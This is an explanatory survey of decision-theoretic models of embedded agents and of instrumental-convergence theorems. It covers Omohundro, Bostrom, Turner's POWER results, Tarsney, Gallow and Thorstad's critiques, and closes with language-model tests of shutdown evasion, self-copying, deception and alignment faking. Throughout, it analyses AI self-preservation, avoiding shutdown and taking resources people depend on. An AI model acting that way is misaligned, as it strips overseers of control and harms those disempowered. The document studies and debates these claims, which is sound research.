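These results require every player to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, although they suggest it might be reasonable for members of the same culture or parts of a single mind.

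### Self-AIXI

The assumption is easier to accept for one agent predicting itself. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues designed Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies it might be following, and takes the action that would be best if this mixture chose every later action. Each choice does at least as well as the mixture would. The agent updates the mixture to predict these improved choices, so the improvements accumulate, and the agent can do without AIXI's exhaustive planning.

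Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two conditions. The first is that the mixture contains its true policy. The second is that a single bad action does not leave it much further from the best achievable value than its usual action would. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortfall after the worst action must be less than about 11 per cent larger than after the usual action. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a suitable mixture, but noted that nobody had shown the second condition to hold for any choice of policies and environments. In experiments, computable approximations of Self-AIXI outperformed those of AIXI in three environments and matched them in two.

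Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. Actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. When it plays against its twin, it therefore learns nothing about the twin's choice from its own.

### Universes instead of environments

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* joins the two models. Each hypothesis is a universe, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Suppose two universes are equally likely. The agent and its twin each cooperate with probability 0.9 in the first universe and 0.1 in the second. If the agent cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the twin's chance of cooperating becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the twin's chance of cooperating is 0.18. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is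 worth 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 and defecting is worth 4 × 0.18 + 0.82 = 1.54. Self-AIXI would leave the twin's chance at 0.5 either way, so it would value cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 2.5.

The universal prior gives more weight to such links between agents, because a program for a universe with two similar agents can reuse code and is therefore shorter. If the hypotheses include the true universe, these agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others. To include the true universe, the framework uses either reflective oracles or the Reflective Universal Inductor, a new predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

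The framework avoids dividing 0 by 0 by requiring every history to have a nonzero probability, however small. Demski and Garrabrant object that such fixes guarantee an answer but don't ensure that it is sensible. They imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning at the time, and this expectation may be its only reason for going left.

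### An agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring went further and made the agent a string of bits that the environment computes along with everything else. The best agent is the one with the best starting program:

π* = arg max V(π₁), over programs π₁ of at most l bits

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, ρ gives the environment's probabilities, u is the utility and γₜ is the weight on step t. AIXI's formula takes a maximum in every cycle, but this one does so only at the start, before the environment runs. Orseau and Ring conclude that the only real choice belongs to the programmers, who are themselves part of the environment.

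They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a pattern of cells, and it receives a utility of 1 for each step that its "heart", one part of the pattern, survives. Patterns that move in from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart, so a good starting pattern has to avoid them and may need to learn how.

Such an agent is both embedded and bounded, since it starts with at most l bits and gets only the computing time that the world provides. The formula describes how a designer would rank programs, but not how the winning program would reason. Demski and Garrabrant object that the designer is a kind of superintelligence looking on from outside. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares tried to use formal logic to specify how such an agent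 would reason. One result, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), was an agent that could put off an important task for ever.

### What stays unlimited in each design

| Design | Where the agent is | What stays unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | Outside, but its hypotheses can contain agents like it | Planning, and the computing behind the oracle |
| Self-AIXI | Outside, with a separate model of its own policy | Prediction of policies and environments |
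| *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* | Inside every universe it considers | Prediction over all computable universes, and planning in the full version |
| Orseau and Ring's agent | Inside, run by the environment | The designer's search for the best program |

A limit-computable oracle doesn't make an agent bounded, because a real computer has to stop approximating the oracle at some point and then loses the guarantees.

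A bounded agent also can't do the Bayesian updating that the proofs about prediction rely on. Updating requires each hypothesis to give a probability for each observation. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a small agent might know the exact laws and starting state of its universe but be unable to work out what they imply for tomorrow. It then can't tell whether tomorrow's observation counts for or against that hypothesis. They call this logical uncertainty.

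Assigning probabilities to the unknown consequences doesn't solve the problem, because no computable assignment is consistent with everything that a sufficiently rich theory implies. If an agent starts from an inconsistent assignment and updates on each new proof, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016, replaces consistency with the weaker requirement that nobody can reliably profit by betting against the agent's beliefs, using bets that are quick to compute. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as an early attempt at a counterpart to Solomonoff's method of prediction, to which AIXI had to add a rule for choosing actions.

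## What most goals favour when more options open up

The models so far start from a given goal, such as reward or paperclips, and show how an agent would pursue it. Some conclusions might hold for almost any goal. A courier robot, a chess program and a paperclip maker have different goals, but each would achieve less if somebody switched it off. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, which are steps towards their final ones.

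In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm, because intelligent systems will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, which EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* describes as tendencies that virtually any AI system would have unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. Marvin Minsky gave the example of a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and turns the Earth into computers to help find a proof.

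In the best-known statement of this idea, Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his five categories: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that Bostrom moves from a claim about what would help an agent to a claim about what agents will do.

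Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom defined a "wide range" of goals precisely enough for a proof. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* comes closer with the question of whether the best policies for most briefly describable goals fall within some simple class, such as policies that keep the agent running. A proof would also require a definition of "most". The simplest way to define it is to draw a goal at random and see which options it favours.

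### A choice between one outcome and three

Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, which lets it choose among outcomes B, C and D. If the utility of each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. The best outcome is therefore on the right with probability 3/4. With 99 outcomes on the right, the probability is 0.99.

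The argument requires the outcomes to be interchangeable, meaning that swapping the utilities of any two leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The utilities don't have to be independent. If one outcome, picked at random, has utility 1 and the rest have 0, the probability that going right is better is still 3/4. But if A's utility came from the range 1 to 2 and the others' from 0 to 1, going left would always be better. And if B, C and D were trivial variants of one another and always had equal utility, the probability that going right is better would fall to 1/2.

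A continuous distribution of utilities rules out ties. If each utility is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, going right is better with probability 7/16, going left is better with probability 1/16, and the two are equally good with probability 1/2.

With utilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, going left is worth 0.5 on average and going right is worth 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. Going right is also usually better, but the option that is usually better doesn't always have the higher average.

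### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave an agent a fixed goal, rather than one drawn at random, and asked when it would take resources from a part of the world that its goal ignores. Some critics had argued that powerful agents would leave people alone because resources are plentiful elsewhere.

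The model universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may consume resources or produce more. The agent's utility is a sum of terms, one for each region, that depend on the regions' final states. If a region's term is constant, the agent is indifferent to that region.

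A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. A free lunch produces new resources without needing any to begin with. Solar panels are meant as an example of a cheap lunch, but they don't meet the formal definition, because it requires every action to return at least the resources put into it, and panels return the resources used to build them only later.

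Suppose an agent cares about a factory and is indifferent to a forest. It can reach a utility of 10 using the factory alone, or 13 if it also has energy from the forest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

1. If a cheap lunch in the forest needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves idle, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the forest. The agent can add the lunch to its existing plan. It never has fewer resources than before, so it can still do everything it planned for the factory, and its indifference to the forest means that it loses no utility.
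2. If the lunch supplies the energy that raises the factory's utility from 10 to 13, every optimal strategy takes resources from the forest. Any strategy that doesn't can reach at most 10.
3. The same holds if the agent cares about the forest a little. If the best and worst states of the forest differ by at most 2, the gain of 3 outweighs any possible loss. If they could differ by 4, the theorem doesn't settle what the agent does.

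The regions must be separate so that events in the forest affect the factory only through the agent's resources. The separate terms must be added together so that a gain in one region can make up for a loss in another.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, or it can spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives each region a weight. If region h has no weight and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of h or all but one bit. If h has a positive weight, at most one bit there remains 0, because with two 0s left the agent would burn one and use the energy to flip the other. Anyone living in h who cared about a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose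 it in either case.

This answers the argument from plentiful resources, at least for such agents, because having more energy elsewhere doesn't make the energy in h useless. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that a defender of the argument would have to show that taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it gains, which seems unlikely when each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Similarly, their agent trades with others only while trade brings in more than force would.

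However, the agent must have a use for the extra resources. In the Bit Universe, it wants energy because there are 0s left to flip. Once every bit outside h is a 1, it gains nothing by burning h. The theorems don't show how many goals give an agent a use for more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems also assume an agent that is more or less omniscient and separate from its environment.

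### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions are optimal for most goals in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. They represented each goal as a reward function that depends only on the agent's current state.

In their main example, which Thorstad describes as a pair of rooms, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a smaller room, or enter a larger room. Once it enters a room, it can never leave. Each room has an entrance and two corners, A and B. In the larger room, the agent can stay in either corner for as long as it likes. In the smaller room, it can stay only in corner A, and whenever it visits B it must return to A on the next step.

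A visit distribution records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits counting for less:

f = Σ γᵗ × (the probability of being in each state at step t)

With γ = ½, an agent that starts in corner A and stays there makes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to A. If it alternates between the corners, it makes 4/3 discounted visits to A and 2/3 to B. The value of a policy is the number of discounted visits to each state times that state's reward, added up over all states.

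The agent's options in a state are therefore the visit distributions available from it. After shutdown, the agent has one option. From corner A of the smaller room it has two, staying and alternating. From corner A of the larger room it has three, because it can also move to B and stay. In the larger room, alternating is never the only best option, since the agent could instead stay in whichever corner has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated and can ignore it in their results.

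They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and write their measure of it in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best policy from state s under reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence the reward for the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

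The table below compares the three choices when the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In the second and third columns, the figures for the rooms are for corner A. The last column is for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward.

| Choice | Visit distributions | POWER when γ = 0.9 | Probability of being the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 0.50 | 24% |
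| Enter the smaller room | 2 | 0.59 | 29% |
| Enter the larger room | 3 | 0.67 | 47% |

An agent that cares only about its next reward would choose each action with probability 1/3, because each leads to a single next state. The larger room has an advantage only when the agent looks further ahead.

### What "most reward functions" means

The figures in the table depend on the choice of distribution. If shutdown is certain to be the only state with any reward, shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't depend on that choice, so they defined "most" by rearranging rewards.

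The orbit of a reward function is the set of all ways to assign its rewards to the states. One state has more POWER than another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first state as favour the second. The full definition makes the same comparison using probability distributions over reward functions. In the earlier choice between A and the other three outcomes, the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be arranged in 24 ways, of which 18 favour going right and 6 favour going left. The utilities 1, 1, 0 and 0 can be arranged in six ways, of which three favour going right and three are ties.

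"Most" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it allows an even split. The example with the rooms has eight states. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, three of the eight possible arrangements favour the larger room, three favour the smaller room, and two favour neither.

Turner and colleagues prove that a state has at least as much POWER as another for most reward functions if its visit distributions contain a copy of the other's. A copy is what results from relabelling states by swapping them in pairs. The proof can be followed with the two rooms:

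1. Take a reward function that makes the smaller room better than the larger one. Swap the rewards of corresponding states in the two rooms.
2. The larger room contains a copy of the smaller one, so it now offers everything that the smaller room offered before.
3. Swapping again would restore the original rewards, so the smaller room now offers at most what the larger one offered before.
4. The larger room is therefore better after the swap. Different reward functions remain different when swapped, so every one that favours the smaller room has its own partner that favours the larger room.

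Step 2 requires the exact copy, and step 3 requires the swapping in pairs. Step 4 gives a majority only because every arrangement counts equally.

A similar argument shows that entering the larger room is optimal for at least as many reward functions as entering the smaller one. It also requires that the agent can reach each room's states only through that room's door. If a third door led into corner A of the smaller room, swapping the rewards would also change the value of using that door.

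### Avoiding shutdown

Exact copies are rare in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues can assume less symmetry when the agent maximises its long-run average reward, because that average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on how it gets there. They prove that if an agent could stay in a particular state forever but could also end up elsewhere, ending up elsewhere is optimal for most reward functions.

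A robot will tend not to stay forever in one particular spot in the middle of a room, even if the spot is harmless, but it may well pass through it. It can't pass through shutdown, because it can't reach any other state from there, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, a move that gets the player killed leads to a single final screen, while other moves keep thousands of endings available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though very few resemble the game's real score.

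If the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution and the agent could stay in any of n states other than shutdown, the probability that shutdown is best is at most 1/(n + 1). For the two rooms, n is 3 and the bound is 25 per cent, slightly above the 24 per cent in the table. When n is 999, the bound is one in a thousand.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

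### When more POWER is not the better choice

Optimal policies don't have to seek POWER, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. An agent that goes north can end up in any of three places, and one that goes north-east can reach only two of them. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and north-east to 2/3. But north is optimal with probability only 1/3, because north-east is a shorter route to the two places they share. POWER measures how much an agent can get on average, so an option can lead to more POWER without being the best choice more often.

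POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any reward function. Turner and colleagues note that a person could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that person has the power to win. They compare a state with two easily found exits to a state with three exits, two of which open only if the agent takes exactly the right action out of an astronomical number. For a perfect planner with uniform rewards, the state with three exits has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that has to learn by trial and error will almost certainly find only one of the three, which lowers the figure to 1/2. An agent's limits can therefore affect which state gives it more power.

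*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the earlier results to "retargetable" decision-makers, which can be directed towards different outcomes by changing a parameter such as the reward function. This includes any procedure that decides by the expected utility of outcomes. The extension doesn't require optimal policies or a finite Markov decision process. If an agent can bring about many more outcomes after gaining power, most settings of the parameter will direct it to outcomes that require power.

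### Larger sets of lotteries

Tarsney removes another restriction, the assumption that an agent adds up rewards step by step. His agents care only about the final outcome of a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on their choices and others on chance. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The more lotteries an agent can choose from, the more power it has.

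He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a random agent, which maximises expected utility and picks at random between equally good options. Its utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- **Symmetry:** exchanging the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is.
- **Regularity:** every region of possible utility functions, however small, has some probability.
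- **Non-uniformity:** the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

Tarsney calls a kind of power weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more power as the one with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more power, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions, which do not require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

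| Kind of power | What the more powerful option offers | Convergence | Condition used in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other option offers, and more | Strict | Regularity |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other option offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolute | Non-uniformity |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once the outcomes have been relabelled | Weak | Symmetry |

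Under Proposition 1, when one set of lotteries includes everything in another and more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. Suppose one option guarantees outcome o₁, while the other lets the agent choose between o₁ and o₂. An agent that prefers o₂ takes the larger option, while one that prefers o₁ can get it either way and so tosses a coin. By symmetry each preference has probability 1/2, so the larger option is chosen with probability 3/4. The general proof doesn't need symmetry. For any lottery that only the larger set contains, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all sufficiently similar functions. Regularity gives these functions a positive probability, which is enough to make the larger set the more likely choice.

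Proposition 2 concerns interiority. Suppose the smaller set contains only the lottery that gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while the larger set also lets the agent move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. If the agent values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, the original lottery is worth 0.5, and moving 0.1 of probability from the worst outcome to the best raises this to 0.6. Only an agent that values all three outcomes equally would gain nothing, and the non-uniformity condition excludes such an agent.

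Such an agent would also take risks to gain power. If an attempt to reach the larger set fails with probability p, and failure yields the worst outcome, the attempt is worth 0.6 × (1 − p), so the agent prefers it to the smaller set when p is below 1/6. Tarsney shows that every agent with non-uniform preferences will accept some such risk whenever interiority holds.

Tarsney uses inclusion to explain several classic instrumental goals. If a surviving agent can get the same lottery by doing nothing as it would get by being destroyed, survival only adds to its options. Free information also only adds options, because the agent can always ignore it. Resources that help with any goal might even provide interiority. But he admits that these cases are idealised. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so one set of lotteries will rarely contain the other.

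Permuted inclusion is an attempt to compare options that lead to different outcomes. Proposition 3 shows that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option in this sense, but it may be no more likely. Tarsney's counterexample has three outcomes, o₁, o₂ and o₃:

- Going up gives them probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).
- Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), or any mixture of the two.

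Swapping the labels of o₁ and o₂ turns the upper path's lottery into the first of the two on the lower path. The lower path also offers a second lottery, so going down gives more power by this definition. But o₃ has a probability of 1/6 in all three lotteries, so only o₁ and o₂ affect the choice. Going up is worth (u₁ − u₂)/6 more than the first lower lottery and (u₁ − u₂)/3 more than the second, where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of o₁ and o₂. An agent therefore goes up if it prefers o₁ and down if it prefers o₂, and by symmetry these two preferences are equally likely.

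The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway. With independent uniform utilities, it raises the average value of going down from 0.5 to about 0.53, but as with the detour in Turner and colleagues' example, the higher average doesn't make going down the best option more often.

Proposition 3 depends on symmetry in a way that the other two don't. When one set of lotteries contains the other, an agent with more options can always do what it would have done with fewer, whatever its goal. This is no longer guaranteed when the two sets lead to different outcomes, because an agent may strongly prefer outcomes that only the less powerful option offers. The proof relies on the opposite preference being just as likely.

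Tarsney recovers strict convergence by requiring the interior of the larger set to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Some agents would value the smaller set and its copy equally. They prefer the larger set because it lets them improve on the copy, and agents whose preferences lean slightly towards the smaller set do too. These additional agents make the larger set the more likely choice.

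## From most goals to a prediction about one agent

The theorems about power concern randomly drawn goals, or all the ways of rearranging a goal. Using them to predict what one agent that somebody has built will do means assuming that the agent makes choices in roughly the way the theorems require and that its goal resembles a random draw. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe must also show that the agent would want a great deal of power.

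### Whether the agent maximises expected utility

Tarsney's theorems assume that agents maximise expected utility. One defence of this assumption is the coherence argument, which he credits to Yudkowsky. If an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, someone can offer it a series of choices that is certain to leave it worse off. Training or competition would then tend to remove such agents.

Suppose a courier robot prefers van A to van B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to a van it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to get C, then B, then A again. It now has the van it started with and is $3 poorer. No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

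Tarsney is sceptical of the coherence argument and points to critical appraisals by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. One gap in the argument concerns agents that have no preference between some options. Suppose the robot prefers a van with a full tank to the same van with an empty one, but has no preference between either of them and a motorbike. No utility function fits this either, because the motorbike would need the same utility as both vans, whose utilities differ. A trader could try to get the robot to swap the full van for the motorbike and then the motorbike for the empty van. But the robot can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Training also creates no pressure to remove a weakness that nobody exploits.

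Even a sound coherence argument would establish little about power. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, every policy is best for some utility function, such as one that rewards only following that policy. The theorems about power require a utility function that depends on outcomes. Tarsney accepts that an agent might also care about its own actions and be strongly averse to seeking power, in which case no kind of power would attract every agent. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about the agent should think it as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so the weaker forms of convergence might still hold.

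The results on retargetable decision-makers avoid the question. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, imagine that Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and eat either a cherry or an apple. If the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, a maximiser chooses the ghost. If the ghost's utility is swapped with the cherry's, the maximiser chooses the cherry, and if it is swapped with the apple's, the maximiser chooses the apple. Each setting of the utilities that leads to death can therefore be rearranged into two that lead to survival. In general, if n rearrangements each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

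The settings needn't be utilities. A procedure might take a number from 1 to 6 and send Pac-Man into the ghost only on a 1, so five of the six settings keep him alive. But if a procedure always sends him into the ghost, no setting can redirect it and the theorem doesn't apply.

Doubts about expected utility therefore don't affect this theorem, but it still counts settings. Turner and Tadepalli point out that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. Developers choose their settings deliberately, so if they know how, they can redirect an easily retargeted process away from power as easily as towards it.

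### What random desires favour

Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random. He assumes that every possible world has the same expected value for her, that values above and below this average are equally likely, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. Under these assumptions, she is equally likely to prefer either of two acts in any one-off decision, even if one of them brings resources and the other doesn't.

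This seems to conflict with Tarsney's example, in which an agent chooses the larger set of options with probability 3/4. The examples differ in two ways. Tarsney's agent gets to choose again later, and it treats o₁ as the same outcome however it comes about, whereas Gallow's worlds include what Sia did to reach them, because she might care about that too. If Sia could also choose again later, she would compare one world on the smaller side with the better of two on the larger side. If all three values come from the same distribution, she would pick the larger side with probability 2/3.

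Sia is therefore biased towards keeping later choices open. Similar reasoning favours keeping her desires. If she keeps them, she can later choose whichever of two things she now prefers, but if she changes them, she will choose according to her new desires.

Sia is also biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single world, and each of two others leads to one of four equally likely worlds. Averaging over four worlds brings expected utility closer to the middle, so the certain act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. If the worlds' values follow the same normal distribution, Sia chooses the certain act with probability 0.40 and each of the others with probability 0.30.

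Gallow finds no general bias towards the other goals on Bostrom's list: survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Sia may even leave more to chance by improving her own thinking, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. Survival often keeps choices open, but not always. Suppose she can play up to nine rounds of Russian roulette, each with a 1 in 6 chance of death, and can stop safely before any round. She has ten plans, from stopping at once to playing all nine rounds. Nine of the ten begin with a round of roulette, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably play.

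These biases also make some choices more likely than others without necessarily making them likely. Gallow concludes that they give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so his results don't show that real situations would rarely favour survival or resources.

### Whether training resembles a random draw

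Thorstad objects to counting rearranged goals at all. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make this person a robber, but that matters only if they could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects the same to be true of a superintelligent agent that can learn values and has had reasonably good, though imperfect, training.

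Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who built on Turner and colleagues' model, argued in 2023 that power-seeking can be probable in trained agents too. Counting outcomes could still apply if training settles an agent's goals only for familiar situations. Suppose a courier robot trained in one city must choose between shutting down and entering a new district with nine possible destinations. If its training doesn't affect how it values these ten outcomes, shutting down is best with probability 1/10. If it has learned to obey instructions and still obeys them in the new district, the outcomes aren't interchangeable and the 1/10 figure doesn't apply.

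Which of these is more realistic depends on how goals carry over to new situations. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such failures become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. But training could also lead to more power-seeking than drawing goals at random would, for example if it rewarded finishing tasks by any means.

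His objection applies to every result that relies on exchanging the values of outcomes, including the theorems of Turner and colleagues, those of Turner and Tadepalli, and Tarsney's results about relabelled outcomes. It doesn't apply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose agent has a fixed goal, or to the case where one set of options includes everything in another.

Thorstad's Dreamland example also challenges the counting. In the choice between shutdown and two rooms, it replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states, the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The two rooms have four corners between them, so the best of these 101 states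 lies in Dreamland with probability 97/101, or about 96 per cent. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would go to Dreamland and stay there.

A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then developers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the dream states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the counting argument, because the original reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown was that shutdown is only one state among many.

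A better version of the second reply is that an agent caring about parcels has reason to distinguish between states of a city but not between ways of counting sheep, so it would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown. This is a good reason to expect some agents to resist shutdown, but it relies on knowing what they care about, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How much power the agent would seek

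Thorstad divides the thesis of instrumental convergence into three claims of increasing strength:

- Goal realization: certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

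Money helps people achieve most goals, and most people try to get some. Few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Something can also be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try for it, given the time it would take and the risk of failure.

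In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a related problem about what it means for an action to promote a goal. Opening an umbrella full of holes doesn't promote the goal of staying dry, so that goal gives nobody a reason to open it. Bostrom's argument requires that acting to acquire extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues that neither main philosophical account of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports this claim.

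The shutdown theorem doesn't establish catastrophic goal pursuit either. Thorstad points out that an agent that resists shutdown would be harder to stop if it wanted to disempower people, but its resistance doesn't show that it would want this. He also argues that a slightly wrong goal isn't enough to make an agent dangerous. An agent that values green tea a little too highly is misaligned but poses no threat to humanity. A dangerous agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so much that the possible gains outweigh that harm.

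In the earlier example of the factory and the forest, the agent took the forest's energy because it cared little or nothing about the forest. If it valued the loss of the forest at −1,000, it wouldn't take the energy for a gain of 3. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong for agents that care substantially about people, even if their other values are poor. It doesn't apply to an agent that is indifferent to people and can use the resources they depend on.

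### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney identifies a limit that remains even if goals are random. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
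|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each type is, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that, as a result, no ranking of all possible situations, by power or by anything else, can predict the more likely choice in every case.

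An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, defined here as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no situation has a higher expected utility than having absolute power. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available probabilities makes only a small difference to expected utility.

An agent might still decline to try for near-absolute power. Suppose such power is worth 0.99 and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.3 will try if its chance of success is above about 30 per cent, but one whose prospects are worth 0.95 needs a chance above about 96 per cent. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and pursuing power has serious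 downsides.

Absolute power in this sense doesn't always come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that any of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't defer to one another.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models show such behaviour. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, published by Yufei He and colleagues in 2025, presents 76 tasks that cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception.

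Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these tasks to test one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at several points in its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each response showed instrumental behaviour.

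| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

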